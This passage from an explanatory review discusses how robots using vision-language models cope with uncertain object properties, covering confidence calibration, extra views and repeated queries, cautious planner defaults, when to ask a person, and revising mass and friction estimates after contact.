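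Qwen had the best calibration overall in the study. It tended to be more confident when it was right, but the correlations were modest, at about 0.3 when it received only camera images. InternVL's confidence was misleading in some settings. With 26 to 32 images, it tended to be more confident when it was wrong, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.52. Adding data from the robot's motion and laser sensors made the correlation weakly positive again. A confidence threshold that works with one kind of input could therefore fail with another.

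A designer can turn raw scores into probabilities by fitting a curve to labelled examples, as Tayal and Nambi do for whole frames. For object tags, the examples would have to resemble scenes in the robot's own kitchen, including half-hidden and transparent objects.

### More views and more queries

A second view can reveal an object hidden in the first. Yao and colleagues measured how much viewpoint matters by preventing the models from moving. The table gives the F1 scores.

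| Available movement | Further-trained Qwen3-VL-4B | GPT-5.5 | Seed-2.0-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and looking around | 45.3 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Looking around from one spot | 29.2 | 28.4 | 22.8 |
| One fixed view | 24.8 | 23.0 | 17.8 |

Seed-2.0-Pro scored nearly twice as high when it could move freely. GPT-5.5 gained less, perhaps because it spent 58% of its actions turning in place. Moving helps partly because the model can reach other parts of the room, so two cameras over a counter would probably help less.

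*Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.5 writes several short phrases for each object, from a bare noun to a fuller description, and SAM 3 uses them to search every camera view. The software then matches the 3D points across views before drawing a box around the object. This gives several chances to find an object that one phrase or camera would miss, but the system needs a reliable way to match the views.

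Brunke and colleagues repeat a question and take the majority answer, which reduces only random errors. If a model answers correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 89.6% of the time. But voting cannot determine whether an opaque mug is full. Changing the view or the wording between queries should help more than repeating the same query, because the errors are then less likely to match.

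### Cautious defaults and questions

When the evidence remains poor, the robot needs a default. *LEASH* (2026), which adds safety checks to a robot's planner, has a written rule that if essential safety evidence is missing or conflicting, the planner must not claim certainty it lacks or submit the questionable action. Another rule requires the planner to look for a safer way to do an acceptable task before refusing.

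Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on the avoidance threshold. Suppose 5% of the objects in a kitchen are fragile and the robot has learned nothing about the one in front of it. The 0.05 chance that the object is fragile exceeds the threshold of 0.04, so the robot should take the detour. If the detour cost were 5 instead of 2, the threshold would be 0.10 and the robot should brush past. A rule of avoiding every uncertain object would make the robot take the detour in both cases.

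A person can often tell the robot what its camera cannot show, such as whether a mug is full. Asking questions greatly improved accuracy in Hashimoto and colleagues' ownership tests, but those tests did not cover fragility.

Questions are most useful when the estimate is near the threshold. Without asking, the robot chooses the cheaper of the detour and the risk, at a cost of 2 or 50p. If it asks and gets a correct answer, it pays for the detour only when the object is fragile, at an average cost of 2p. The saving before counting the interruption is

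min(2, 50p) − 2p

The saving is 0.48 at p = 0.01, peaks at 1.92 at p = 0.04, and is 1.60 at p = 0.20. Choosing when to ask therefore also requires calibrated probabilities, because the robot will not ask about the inherited mug if the model gives a wrong tag high confidence.

### Correcting a guess after contact

A robot can also learn from what happens when it touches something. In CoRAL, a VLM first guesses each object's mass and friction, and the planner uses these guesses to predict how the object will move. After repeated failures, a language model revises the guesses using a record of the robot's actions and the object's movements.

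In the cutting-board task, four rounds of revision reduced the average error in mass from 0.29 to 0.11 kilograms and in friction from 0.14 to 0.06. Always guessing the middle of each range would have given similar errors, but the robot didn't know the ranges. Success rose from 2 in 10 trials to 5 in 10.

| What the planner knew | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| VLM's first guesses | 2 |
| Revised guesses | 5 |
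| True mass and friction | 5 |
| True positions | 7 |
| True positions, mass and friction | 8 |

Ten trials are too few to establish differences of two or three successes, but the pattern suggests that once the robot had revised its guesses, locating the board was a bigger problem than estimating its mass. Cicek and colleagues reach the same conclusion and blame tracking failures when the gripper hides part of the board. The real arm completed the task in 4 of 10 trials, but a motion-capture system supplied the positions, so those trials do not show how well the method handles tracking errors from ordinary cameras.

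Correcting estimates after contact works well for mass and friction because a failed push usually leaves a cutting board intact. It is riskier for fragile objects. If the VLM overestimates the mass of a thin glass, the robot may push too hard on the first attempt, and the error shows only when the glass tips over or breaks. A slow, gentle push would be safer and could reveal by its weight that a mug is full, but it would not reveal a crack.
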